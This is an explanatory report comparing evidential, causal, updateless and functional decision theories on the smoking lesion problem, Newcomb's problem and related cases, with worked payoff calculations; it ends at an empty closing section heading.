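# Whether updateless decision theory can agree with evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem

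## The smoking lesion and the theories that judge it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. Decision theorists test their theories on invented cases, and one of the best known is the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smokers get lung cancer far more often than other people, but smoking is harmless, and a hidden lesion causes both the habit and the disease. A woman who knows this and would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

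Philosophers disagree about such cases because they disagree about what makes an act worth choosing. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that she performs it. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so on the usual reading she refrains. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Smoking does not cause cancer, so she smokes.

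Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a newer theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. She picks the policy that is best by her prior, the probabilities she held before observing anything, and then follows it. UDT is reputed to recommend smoking, on the ground that no policy changes who has the lesion. That reputation is a little odd, since UDT grew out of a way of thinking about consequences that is much closer to EDT than to CDT. The question is therefore whether UDT and EDT can recommend the same act here.

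### The problem in numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the case to Brian Skyrms and assign it payoffs in dollars, which represent units of utility. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, whether or not she later dies of cancer, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. The agent cannot observe or affect the lesion.

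These figures leave open how tightly smoking and the lesion go together, and EDT cannot do without that information. Suppose, then, here and in everything that follows, that half the population has the lesion, that 90% of carriers smoke, and that 10% of non-carriers smoke. Suppose also that everybody would get the same $1,000 from smoking. (Yudkowsky and Soares, when they model the case in detail, give non-carriers a slight dislike of it. That difference starts to matter once the agent's desires come into the story.) In a population of 2,000 the proportions come out in whole people:

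| Group | People | Get cancer | Escape cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers who smoke | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| Carriers who refrain | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Non-carriers who smoke | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Non-carriers who refrain | 900 | 9 | 891 |

Of the 1,000 smokers, 892 get cancer, compared with 108 of the 1,000 refrainers. This link disappears when carriers and non-carriers are considered separately, though someone who had only the totals would blame the cigarettes. Carriers get cancer at a rate of 99% whether they smoke or not, and non-carriers at a rate of 1%. The Alignment Forum entry *Smoking Lesion* stipulates that smoking and cancer have no further correlation once we fix whether the lesion is present.

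### How EDT and CDT value the two acts

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write EDT and CDT in a form that shows how little separates them. Let K stand for a way the world might be in those respects that the act does not influence, and let u(K, A) be the utility of doing act A when K holds. Then, summing over every K:

EDT value of A = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(K, A)

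CDT value of A = Σ Pr(K) × u(K, A)

(The full formulas contain a second sum, over the things that the act does influence, but it drops out here because the only effect of smoking is a pleasure that the agent is certain to get.) EDT and CDT differ only in how they weight each K. EDT uses the probability of K given that the agent does A, while CDT uses the unconditional probability of K.

In the smoking lesion problem, K has two values, cancer and no cancer. The probability of no cancer is 0.108 for someone who smokes and 0.892 for someone who doesn't. The unconditional probability of no cancer is 0.5.

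| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.108 × $1,001,000 + 0.892 × $1,000 = $109,000 | 0.892 × $1,000,000 + 0.108 × $0 = $892,000 |
| CDT | 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 | 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000 |

EDT therefore recommends refraining and CDT recommends smoking. The EDT figures are the average outcomes for the people in the population who actually smoke and for those who refrain. The CDT figures are the average outcomes that would result if all 2,000 people were made to smoke, or if all 2,000 were made to refrain.

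CDT favours smoking by exactly $1,000 however common the lesion is, because smoking adds $1,000 with or without the lesion and doesn't affect whether the smoker has it. EDT's margin depends on how much more common the lesion is among smokers than among refrainers. With the present numbers the gap is 80 percentage points (90% against 10%), and EDT would go on recommending refraining until the gap shrank to about a tenth of one point. Small corrections to the frequencies therefore wouldn't make EDT recommend smoking, but a reason to think that the smoker's act gives her no evidence about the lesion would. The "tickle defence" is an attempt to supply such a reason. It holds that she can already feel her craving and so learns nothing more from giving in to it.

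Refraining strikes most people as a mistake, because the agent is sure that smoking will do her no harm and abstaining only avoids a piece of evidence. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about EDT, but they first state the case for it fairly. If the agent wants to estimate how well off she would be after doing A, the only worlds that matter are those in which she does A, and the probability of K in those worlds is Pr(K | A). That reasoning is hard to fault as a description of what she should expect, but its critics deny that it is the right basis for a choice.

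### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is related to the smoking lesion and better known. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and has left it empty otherwise.

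The two formulas apply as before, with K now the contents of the opaque box. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing however likely the box is to be full, because the agent's choice cannot change its contents.

Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reports more than fifty years of debate over Newcomb's problem without a consensus. One-boxers point out that they nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, and that the agent can choose which group to join. Two-boxers imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent may as well take both without waiting for the signal.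 (A doctor who had seen a scan of the agent's arteries would likewise advise her to smoke, whatever the scan showed.) Schwarz's two-boxer also replies that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

Philosophers looked for cases more realistic than Newcomb's demon. Cases like the smoking lesion, in which a physical common cause rather than a prediction of the choice links the act to a good or bad state, are called medical Newcomb problems. Schwarz recounts a real precedent, in which tobacco companies answered the cancer statistics of the 1950s by suggesting that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the cancer. The companies assumed that customers who believed this would keep smoking. If EDT is right, those customers should have quit anyway, since smoking is equally bad news on either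 explanation. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems* (2021), a commentary on a book by EDT's defender Arif Ahmed, Schwarz observes that almost everyone thinks this is the wrong advice. This agreement makes medical cases useful to EDT's critics, because EDT's defenders can no longer reply that the right answer is in dispute.

### Why "one-boxing" and "refraining" became a pair

Writers often treat one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and refraining from smoking in the smoking lesion as the same move, and two-boxing and smoking as its opposite. This habit goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who noticed in 1978 that relabeling turns one calculation into the other. Yudkowsky and Soares match a disposition to one-box with the absence of the lesion, the prediction with the cancer, a full box with survival, and taking both boxes with smoking. In each problem, an earlier process that the agent's physical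 act cannot affect settles whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand as well. An agent who one-boxes or refrains gives up the thousand because giving it up is a sign that she gets the million.

The numbers do not quite match, because the relabelled model makes the act a perfect sign of the lesion, whereas under the present assumptions one smoker in ten has no lesion. This difference only changes EDT's values from $990,000 and $11,000 to $892,000 and $109,000. Neither EDT nor CDT can treat the problems differently, and Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent could not consistently one-box and smoke. She would have to either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain.

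Yudkowsky and Soares reject that conclusion. Their argument begins with a test that Yudkowsky had proposed earlier, in which a CDT agent can sign either, both or neither of two binding contracts. One commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the predictor makes its prediction. The other commits her not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She will eagerly sign the Newcomb contract, because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and so makes the million far more likely. She will turn down the smoking contract, because it costs her $1,000 and does not improve her health. If the two problems were the same in every respect that matters to a decision, she would treat the contracts alike.

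The test is decisive for a causal theorist but has less force against an evidential one. An EDT agent who believes that people with the lesion seldom sign pledges against smoking has the same reason to sign as to refrain from smoking, because signing would be welcome evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. Whether her early commitment is in fact evidence about the lesion depends on how the lesion works, a detail missing from the story.

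Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems differ because a good predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, while a lesion contains no model of anyone. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum, though no signal passes between them, and the predictor is related to the agent in roughly the same way. If the agent's reasoning had come out differently, the prediction would have been different too, but the agent's arteries would be the same. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the reasoning and the prediction "subjunctive dependence". Their own theory, functional decision theory, evaluates each possible output of the agent's decision function by changing everything that subjunctively depends on that output and nothing else. It recommends one-boxing and smoking. They name Wei Dai's work on UDT among its forerunners,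 but UDT does not include their method for deciding what depends on what.

### Updateless choice

Wei Dai (2009) introduced UDT in a forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, by asking the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Dai treats the physical world as a program that somewhere runs S as a subroutine. Since the algorithm does not know which program its world is, it has a list of candidates, each with a fixed weight. For every possible output, it estimates how all the candidate programs would run if S returned that output on input X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

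Dai's algorithm never revises the weights and keeps every world in the sum, whereas a Bayesian agent who observes X rules out the worlds in which she would not have observed it and scales up the rest. Most of the worlds a Bayesian would rule out make no difference to the comparison, because they run the same way whatever S returns on X. The exceptions are worlds where the algorithm never receives X as input but somebody has worked out what it would do if it did.

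Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. An agent holding $100 meets an accurate predictor, who tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks for the $100. On tails, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. An agent who sees heads and updates on it compares $0 with $100 and keeps her money. By the prior, a policy of paying on heads yields $0 or $10,100 with equal probability, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing always yields $100. The updateless agent therefore pays. According to the *Updateless Decision Theory* entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted, both EDT and CDT recommend refusing once the agent has seen the coin, though either kind of agent would have agreed to pay if asked early enough.

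The 2009 algorithm still selected one output for one input, and in 2010 Dai found that this was not quite enough. The LessWrong entry gives an example with another coin. The agent sees how it landed and asks for either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation shows that she would have asked for a different sum had it landed the other way. An agent who optimises only her answer to heads has to guess her answer to tails. If she is more than two-thirds confident that it would be $10, her best reply is $10, so she can end up asking for the smaller sum however the coin lands. An agent who compares whole policies sees that asking for $20 on both sides is best. Dai therefore changed the algorithm to choose the complete mapping from inputs to outputs, then look up the entry for the input received.

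McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, condenses the repaired version into one formula. For each policy f, summing over every E:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a complete history of all the candidate worlds, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability that E would be the history if the algorithm implemented f. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves its workings as an open problem. It is fairly clear what M should look like when the candidate world contains a predictor who simulates the agent, but much less clear when the world contains a lesion that makes some people likelier to smoke than others. The formula leaves open whether adopting the smoking policy raises the probability of the lesion under M.

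### What agreement would turn on

The agent in the smoking lesion problem chooses between two policies, smoking and refraining, and observes nothing relevant before she acts. She therefore has no update to forgo, so refusing to update cannot separate UDT from EDT in this case. The LessWrong entry describes UDT as treating consequences the way EDT does. Read literally, that description gives updateless EDT, which applies EDT once, to the choice of a whole policy, before any observation. If adopting a policy were as strong a sign of the lesion as performing the act is in the table of 2,000 people, updateless EDT would arrive at the same $109,000 and $892,000 and would refrain. It would smoke if adopting a policy were no evidence about the lesion.

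Whether UDT and EDT recommend the same act depends partly on whether the lesion affects the agent's desires or her decision procedure, the algorithm that turns her information into an act. It also depends on whether one evaluates a policy as if the lesion had no influence on which policy she chooses, or only in the worlds where an agent with that policy could exist. Finally, it depends on whose payoffs she counts, because a policy can be bad news for the people who follow it without changing the number of people in the population who get cancer.

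## Why updateless reasoning is usually said to recommend smoking

The view that UDT recommends smoking goes back to Dai, who invented the theory and has called the smoking lesion a central motivation for it. He recalled thinking, while reading about the problem, that EDT would solve it if the agent knew her own source code and conditioned on that before weighing her acts. He judged that this repair didn't quite work, but it later helped him formulate UDT.

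Suppose the lesion makes smoking more common only by making some kinds of source code more common than others. Two people who run the same code on the same information will then do the same thing, whether or not they have the lesion. If 70% of the people with the agent's code have the lesion, she should put her own chance of having it at 70% before she acts, and neither smoking nor refraining gives her a reason to revise that estimate. Under EDT, the expected value of smoking is then $305,000 and that of refraining is $304,000, so EDT recommends smoking.

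The repair runs into at least two difficulties. First, a deterministic program's code settles what the program will do. An agent who worked out from her code that she was going to smoke would give refraining a probability of zero, and EDT cannot evaluate an act with probability zero. Second, in Newcomb's problem, the prediction also depends on the code. An agent who has conditioned on her code, and who treats the prediction as settled too, will see no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. UDT avoids both difficulties by leaving the code's output open. The agent knows that she is running S, but she considers how the world would go for each output S might return.

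### Wiping the slate clean

The forum user AlephNeil (2010) argued explicitly in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* that UDT recommends smoking. He draws decision problems as trees. At some nodes the player acts, and at others nature picks a branch with fixed probabilities. Problems like Newcomb's need a third kind of node, where the branch depends on the player's strategy even if she hasn't carried it out yet. He compares the predictors at these nodes to telepathic robots. On his account, UDT picks the strategy with the highest average utility over the whole tree.

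AlephNeil argues that UDT recommends smoking because the smoking lesion differs from Newcomb's problem in where the agent's source code comes from. If the lesion problem had the same tree as Newcomb's, with only a looser connection between the early event and the player's choice, UDT would refrain. In Dai's formulation, other parts of the world may read the source code S and simulate it, but the decision-maker controls what S contains. Newcomb's predictor only reads S. The lesion somehow makes people choose to smoke without changing what they want, and AlephNeil can make sense of this only if the lesion has partly written their source code before they had any control over it. An agent who follows UDT decides afresh what the code should be. This removes the correlation between lesion and decision, so the lesion becomes an ordinary act of nature with a fixed probability, and smoking is the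 better strategy.

In this report, clean-slate evaluation means valuing a policy as if the lesion had no influence on which policy the agent chooses. When half the population has the lesion, this gives smoking a value of $501,000 and refraining a value of $500,000, the same as under CDT.

One commenter praised AlephNeil's summary of UDT but added that reframing the smoking lesion to get the correct answer "seems like cheating". The complaint has some force, because the lesion in the problem influences what people choose, and AlephNeil reaches his verdict by exempting the agent from that influence. A carrier who follows his reasoning and lights a cigarette has done what carriers usually do. If the lesion can affect part of her code, it may also have affected the part that makes her confident that her choice is free of its influence.

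AlephNeil's treatment of the two problems does have a principled basis, though, in the contrast between predictor and lesion that Yudkowsky and Soares later drew. If all 2,000 people in the example had their code rewritten so that they refrained from smoking, 1,000 would still get cancer. But if 2,000 people on their way to meet Newcomb's predictor had their code rewritten so that they took one box, the predictor would fill nearly every box.

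Clean-slate evaluation applies causal reasoning to the agent's code, whereas ordinary CDT applies it to her act. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, formulate CDT using an operation that Judea Pearl devised for causal diagrams, called intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting its value and ignoring the arrows into it, while keeping the arrows out of it. Intervening on the code therefore ignores the arrow from the lesion to the code and keeps the arrow from the code to the prediction. This explains how an agent can one-box and smoke by a single rule, and it means that she smokes for the same reason a causal theorist does.

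AlephNeil's premise that the lesion changes the agent's code but not its desires is controversial. Ahmed thinks a lesion that worked by promoting a decision rule would be absurd. He argues that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of it. EDT and CDT agree about what those people should do, so the lesion must affect their behaviour in some way other than by determining which of the two rules they follow. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that one can just as well imagine a world in which everybody knows the facts about the lesion and would like to smoke. If interviews then found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and refrainers, only a difference in their decision rules could explain the statistics. Neal admits that this story is rather implausible, though not much more so than the usual one. "Source code"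 also covers more than a preference for EDT or CDT. Ahmed's argument doesn't rule out a fault that sometimes returned "smoke" regardless of the agent's reasons, which would affect even people who knew nothing about lesions.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict without appealing to half-written code. Their functional decision theorist gives cancer the same probability p whether she imagines smoking or refraining, so smoking is better whatever p is. They concede in a footnote that the tickle defence yields a version of EDT that smokes, but that version also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they want a rule that smokes and takes only one box.

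Holding p fixed is clean-slate evaluation again, with p equal to 0.5 in this example. Yudkowsky and Soares support it by appeal to results. They expect an agent who one-boxes and smokes to do best on average over repeated encounters with the two problems. But in the actual population, smokers do far worse on average than refrainers. Smokers do better only when the agents being compared are equally likely to have the lesion. A critic who doubts that the agent may regard her chance of having the lesion as independent of her choice will also doubt this comparison, so the appeal to results cannot settle the dispute.

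### What the refusal to update contributes

None of these arguments relies on updatelessness itself. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher Paul Christiano objected to placing CDT, EDT and UDT along a single spectrum. He prefers a box with two axes, one for whether a theory is updateless and the other for whether it is causal or evidential.

The smoking lesion and counterfactual mugging (the case in which a predictor asks for $100 after a coin lands heads) differ along separate axes:

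| How the agent values her options | She updates, then chooses an act | She chooses a policy by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentially, by conditioning on the choice | Refrain; keep the $100 | Refrain; pay the $100 |
| Causally, by intervening on the choice | Smoke; keep the $100 | Smoke; pay the $100 |

The entry for an evidential policy-chooser assumes that adopting a policy is as strong a sign of the lesion as performing the act. The decision about the $100 differs between the columns because seeing heads rules out the branch in which a willingness to pay earns $10,000. The decision about smoking is the same in both because the agent sees nothing before she acts, so she has no branch to rule out. A craving would be an observation and could make a difference, but the problem as it stands doesn't include one.

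AlephNeil makes the related point that the standard Bayesian recipe of updating and then maximising assumes the agent knows how likely each outcome is given each act. Where EDT and CDT diverge, he notes, someone has to choose between them "dogmatically" before the problem is well defined. UDT requires the same choice, because Dai left the workings of M open. AlephNeil fills this gap with his remarks about source code. With a different M, UDT could refrain from smoking and still be updateless.

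### Conditioning on a policy

Updateless EDT takes M to be an ordinary conditional probability, so that the value of a policy depends on how common the lesion is among those who adopt it. Let s be the proportion of carriers among people who adopt the smoking policy, and r the proportion among people who adopt the refraining policy. If everybody carries out her policy, the values are:

Smoke = $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98s)

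Refrain = $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98r)

When s and r are both 50%, the formulas give the clean-slate values of $501,000 and $500,000. When s is 60% and r is 40%, smoking is worth $403,000 and refraining $598,000. When s is 90% and r is 10%, they are worth $109,000 and $892,000, as in ordinary EDT.

For updateless EDT to arrive at $892,000, then, carriers and non-carriers must differ in the policies they adopt as sharply as they differ in what they do. The simplest way for that to happen is for the lesion to influence which policy people adopt, and for people then to do what their policy says. The 1,000 smokers and the 1,000 people with a smoking policy are then the same people. This is very close to AlephNeil's own picture, in which the lesion writes part of the code. He concludes that the agent should smoke because he deletes the lesion's contribution before comparing policies. An agent who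 conditions on her policy treats that contribution as evidence, and she refrains. (Intervening and conditioning do not exhaust the possibilities. Proof-based UDT searches for proofs of what follows from each output, and selection evaluation counts only the worlds where an agent with the policy could be found.)

Everitt and colleagues make the difference between the two kinds of evidence precise. They study agents who act and observe in turn, in an environment whose hidden state may influence the agents' own acts. In their action-evidential theory, the agent predicts the next observation by conditioning on the past and on the act she is about to perform. In their policy-evidential theory, she conditions on everything she would do from then on, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. The two theories coincide in a problem with only one decision, because the agent's policy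 is then just her act. On their account, CDT has only one sequential version. Intervening on future acts provides no evidence about the hidden state, so it makes no difference whether the causal theorist intervenes on one act or on all of them.

Their example is the toxoplasmosis problem, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion. They find the original confusing because smoking is known to cause cancer. In their version, a parasite makes its hosts ill and attracts them to cats. The agent is holding a kitten and has to decide whether to pet it. Half of all agents have the parasite, and 80% of infected agents pet the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy ones. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit of utility and the illness subtracts 10.

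EDT assigns a value of −7 to petting and −2 to not petting, while CDT assigns −4 and −5. Both evidential theories therefore recommend leaving the kitten alone, and the causal theory recommends petting it. Everitt and colleagues regard petting as the winning move, although in their model the agents who pet do worse on average than those who don't. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they hold the hidden cause fixed when they compare the acts.

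The two evidential theories differ once the agent has an earlier decision to make. In the sequential version, the agent can first pay a doctor 4 units to remove the parasite. If he doesn't, he is certain to meet a kitten if he is healthy. If he is infected, he meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and falls ill whether or not he meets one.

An action-evidential agent knows that he would leave the kitten alone, but he doesn't count this as evidence that he is healthy until he meets one. He values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, which is worse than the fee, so he goes. A policy-evidential agent counts the same evidence from the start. On the published figures, he values staying away at about −3.5, which is better than the fee, so he doesn't go.

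That −3.5 depends on an arbitrary detail of the formal model, which requires a second act from every agent, including the infected agents who have already fallen ill without meeting a kitten. Their second act has no consequences, and Everitt and colleagues assume that it matches the policy half the time. If these agents had no second act, they would all count as complying with the policy, since none of them petted a kitten. The value of staying away would then fall to about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor after all.

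Suppose instead that a policy is a standing disposition, and that 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy agents are disposed to stay away from kittens even if they never meet one. Staying away is then worth −2, and the agent stays away. This reading fits Everitt and colleagues' informal explanation, in which the agent asks what kind of agent he is. But we can't infer which agents have the disposition among those who never meet a kitten from the frequency of petting among those who do. Treating a policy as evidence requires a view about how the hidden cause is related to the policy, and statistics about acts may not be enough to establish one.

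Policy-evidential theory is also not quite updateless EDT, because it updates on observations. Everitt and colleagues show this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. A policy of looking and then taking one box regardless of the contents has a value of $990,000, as high as any other. They reject this policy because an agent who had seen the contents would want both boxes and would abandon the plan. An updateless agent could follow it, because she would choose a policy once, using the prior, and keep to it. The two theories don't differ in this way in the smoking lesion problem, where the agent has nothing to look at.

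### When the lesion overrides the decision

Even with a single decision, a policy and an act provide the same evidence only if the agent is sure to do what she decides. Suppose that the lesion does not influence what people decide, but forces 20% of carriers to smoke regardless of their decision. These carriers cannot tell that they were forced, and believe that they chose to smoke. Everything else is as before.

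A person's policy is now no evidence about whether they have the lesion, since carriers and non-carriers adopt each policy equally often. Half of the people with either policy escape cancer, which contributes $500,000 to the value of each policy. The smoking policy adds $1,000 of pleasure, so it is worth $501,000. Under the refraining policy, one person in ten is a carrier whom the lesion compels to smoke anyway, so the average pleasure is $100 and the policy is worth $500,100. Updateless EDT therefore recommends smoking, by a margin of $900.

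Acts still carry information. In a population of 2,000 who all mean to refrain, the figures are:

| Group | People | Get cancer | Escape cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers forced to smoke | 200 | 198 | 2 |
| Carriers who refrain | 800 | 792 | 8 |
| Non-carriers who refrain | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

Every smoker is a carrier. Only 1% of the smokers escape cancer, so smoking is worth $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Of the 1,800 who refrain, 998 escape cancer, and refraining is worth about $554,444. An EDT agent who conditions on the act and takes these frequencies to apply to her will refrain, by a margin of more than half a million dollars. (Whether she could reasonably take them to apply to her is a further question.)

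The two calculations describe the same 2,000 people. Ten per cent of them average $11,000 and ninety per cent average $554,444, so the overall average is $500,100, which is the value of the refraining policy. Refraining looks better as an act because the lesion has removed 200 carriers from the group of refrainers. Deciding to join that group cannot improve anyone's prospects, since the decision has no bearing on whether she is a carrier.

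The result holds even if some people mean to smoke. If half the population did, the value of smoking, conditional on the act, would be about $456,455, and it approaches $501,000 as that share approaches 100%. The value of refraining is $554,444 whatever the share. Conditioning on the act therefore favours refraining whenever some people smoke and others refrain, while conditioning on the policy always favours smoking.

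Compulsion could even produce the statistics of the original problem. Suppose that 10% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers decide to smoke, and that the lesion overrides eight out of every nine carriers who decide to refrain. Then 900 of the 1,000 carriers and 100 of the 1,000 non-carriers smoke. EDT still values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $892,000. Updateless EDT values the smoking policy at $501,000 and the refraining policy at about $500,444. If the lesion instead produced the same frequencies by changing people's policies, updateless EDT would recommend refraining, as EDT does. The table of who smokes and who gets cancer therefore does not determine what updateless EDT recommends.

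According to Sylvester Kollin, a doctoral student at Stockholm University, Ahmed defends EDT by arguing that smoking is not a genuine option if the lesion makes the agent smoke by bypassing her beliefs and desires. On this view, the case is no argument against EDT. The 200 compelled smokers in the table didn't choose to smoke, so their cancers aren't evidence about what happens to people who do choose to. If the agent's options are the decisions she can make, she should condition on deciding to smoke and on deciding to refrain. EDT then values deciding to smoke at $501,000 and deciding to refrain at $500,100, so it agrees with updateless EDT.

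This seems right as a defence of EDT, although it requires the evidential theorist to be careful about what counts as an act. An agent who sees herself smoking but cannot tell whether the lesion moved her hand cannot be sure that she chose to smoke. The defence requires only that she can still ask what her decision would indicate. But it also limits how a lesion could lead EDT to recommend against smoking. On Ahmed's view, a lesion that compels the body leaves the agent no choice, and a lesion that promotes a decision rule is absurd, so the lesion would have to affect what she believes or wants.

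## When the lesion works through the agent's desires

If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to smoke, a woman who notices that she wants a cigarette already has the evidence about the lesion that choosing to smoke would give her. This is the tickle defence of EDT, which the philosopher Ellery Eells put in its best-known form in 1982. On his account, a hidden cause can influence a deliberate choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. A rational agent knows what she believes and wants, and once she has taken that into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause.

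Suppose that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers feel an urge to smoke, and that smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the urge and nothing to anyone else. If everyone with the urge smokes and nobody else does, the population of 2,000 divides as it did before, with 900 carriers and 100 non-carriers among the smokers. But a woman who feels the urge now knows, before she chooses, that she has a 90% chance of having the lesion. Her chance of escaping cancer is 10.8% whether or not she smokes.

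| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT value for someone with the urge | $109,000 | $108,000 |
| EDT value for someone without the urge | $892,000 | $892,000 |

EDT therefore recommends smoking to anyone with the urge, by the same $1,000 margin as CDT. The $892,000 that made refraining attractive in the original calculation was the average for people without the urge, and someone who has the urge can't become one of them by refraining. For people without the urge, smoking and refraining are worth the same, so even the slightest cost of smoking would make refraining the better choice.

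An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies whether to smoke if she has the urge and whether to smoke if she doesn't. The lesion affects whether she has the urge but not which policy she chooses, so her policy is not evidence about the lesion, and half of the people with any given policy escape cancer. Never smoking has an expected value of $500,000. Smoking only with the urge adds $1,000 half the time, which raises the expected value to $500,500, and no other policy does better.

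So EDT and UDT both recommend smoking if she feels the urge, although only EDT updates on the urge. The $500,500 is the average of $109,000 and $892,000, the two values EDT assigns after updating. Unlike in counterfactual mugging, what she would do with the urge doesn't affect how things go for her without it, so she can optimise each half of the policy separately.

The two theories still differ over Newcomb's problem. As Yudkowsky and Soares objected, the tickle defence makes an EDT agent take both boxes, at least if the agent can feel whatever inner state the predictor relies on. An updateless evidential agent compares policies before she feels anything. A policy of one-boxing raises the probability that the opaque box is full, while a policy of smoking when she has the urge doesn't change the probability of the lesion, so she one-boxes and smokes.

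Even a small correlation between smoking and the lesion among people with the urge can defeat the tickle defence, because a million dollars is so much more than a thousand. Suppose that 91% of the carriers with the urge give in to it, compared with 90% of the non-carriers. Among people with the urge, 90.1% of those who smoke have the lesion, compared with 89.0% of those who refrain. That one-point difference is worth more than $10,000, so EDT goes back to refraining. It will smoke only if the gap among people with the urge is below a tenth of a point, the same threshold as before. A defender can reply that anything else that sways a deliberate choice must also be a belief or desire that the agent can take into account. That may be true of an agent with perfect self-knowledge, but people are often wrong about what they want.

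### Robots that cannot observe their own desires

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) considers an agent without this self-knowledge. To "steelman" an argument is to repair it into its strongest form. Demski suspected that an agent who took the right updateless perspective and then simply maximised expected utility would never really need causal reasoning. He was looking for a counterexample and thought the standard smoking lesion problem was too badly specified to be one.

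His agents are robots with two components. An "epistemic module" holds the robot's beliefs about the world, which don't include what its utility function is. A "decision module" combines those beliefs with the utility function and picks an act. The epistemic module can't observe the decision module at work, so the robot has no craving from which to infer its utility function. Although the robot uses that function in every calculation, it can learn what the function is only by observing its own acts.

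A factory has produced equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers get 10 units of utility from smoking, while the others lose 1 unit because of the expense. Both types value their own destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and leaves the rest alone. The robots know all this but have never seen the list.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
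|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |

Half of these outcomes never happen, since no smoke-lover survives and no other robot dies. They still enter the calculation because a smoke-lover that doesn't know its type assigns some probability to surviving.

Suppose the robots follow EDT, except that each occasionally smokes at random, at a small exploration rate ε. Let x be the probability of destruction given smoking and y the probability of destruction given refraining. A smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 100x and refraining at −100y, so it prefers to smoke when x − y < 0.1.

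If both types smoked only at the exploration rate, smoking would be no evidence of type, and x and y would both be 0.5. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at −40 and refraining at −50, so it would smoke. But if every smoke-lover smoked and hardly any other robot did, smoking would mean almost certain destruction, so smoke-lovers would value smoking at about −90 and refraining at about 0, and they would stop.

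The population settles in between, where x is 0.6 and y is still about 0.5, because nearly all robots of both types refrain. Each act is then worth −50 to a smoke-lover. Since the two types are equally common, smoke-lovers must smoke 1.5 times as often as the others to make up 60% of smokers. With an exploration rate of 1%, about 15 in every 1,000 smoke-lovers smoke, compared with 10 in every 1,000 of the others.

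A commenter on the post worked out the general case and checked it with a simulation. If a proportion n of the robots are smoke-lovers, and n is below 90%, smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the exploration rate, where

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

At n = 0.5 this gives 1.5, and at n = 0.8 it gives 2.25. Above 90% the pattern changes, because smoking can't add ten percentage points to a robot's already high chance of dying. Smoke-lovers then smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, which is about 53% when n is 95%.

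With equal numbers, then, almost every smoke-lover that follows EDT gives up 10 units of pleasure and dies anyway, ending up with −100. A smoke-lover that follows CDT would smoke, because smoking doesn't affect the hunter's list, and would end up with −90. The other type does no worse under CDT than under EDT. This makes it a better case for CDT than the original problem, where smokers on average fared much worse than refrainers.

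### Why going updateless may not help

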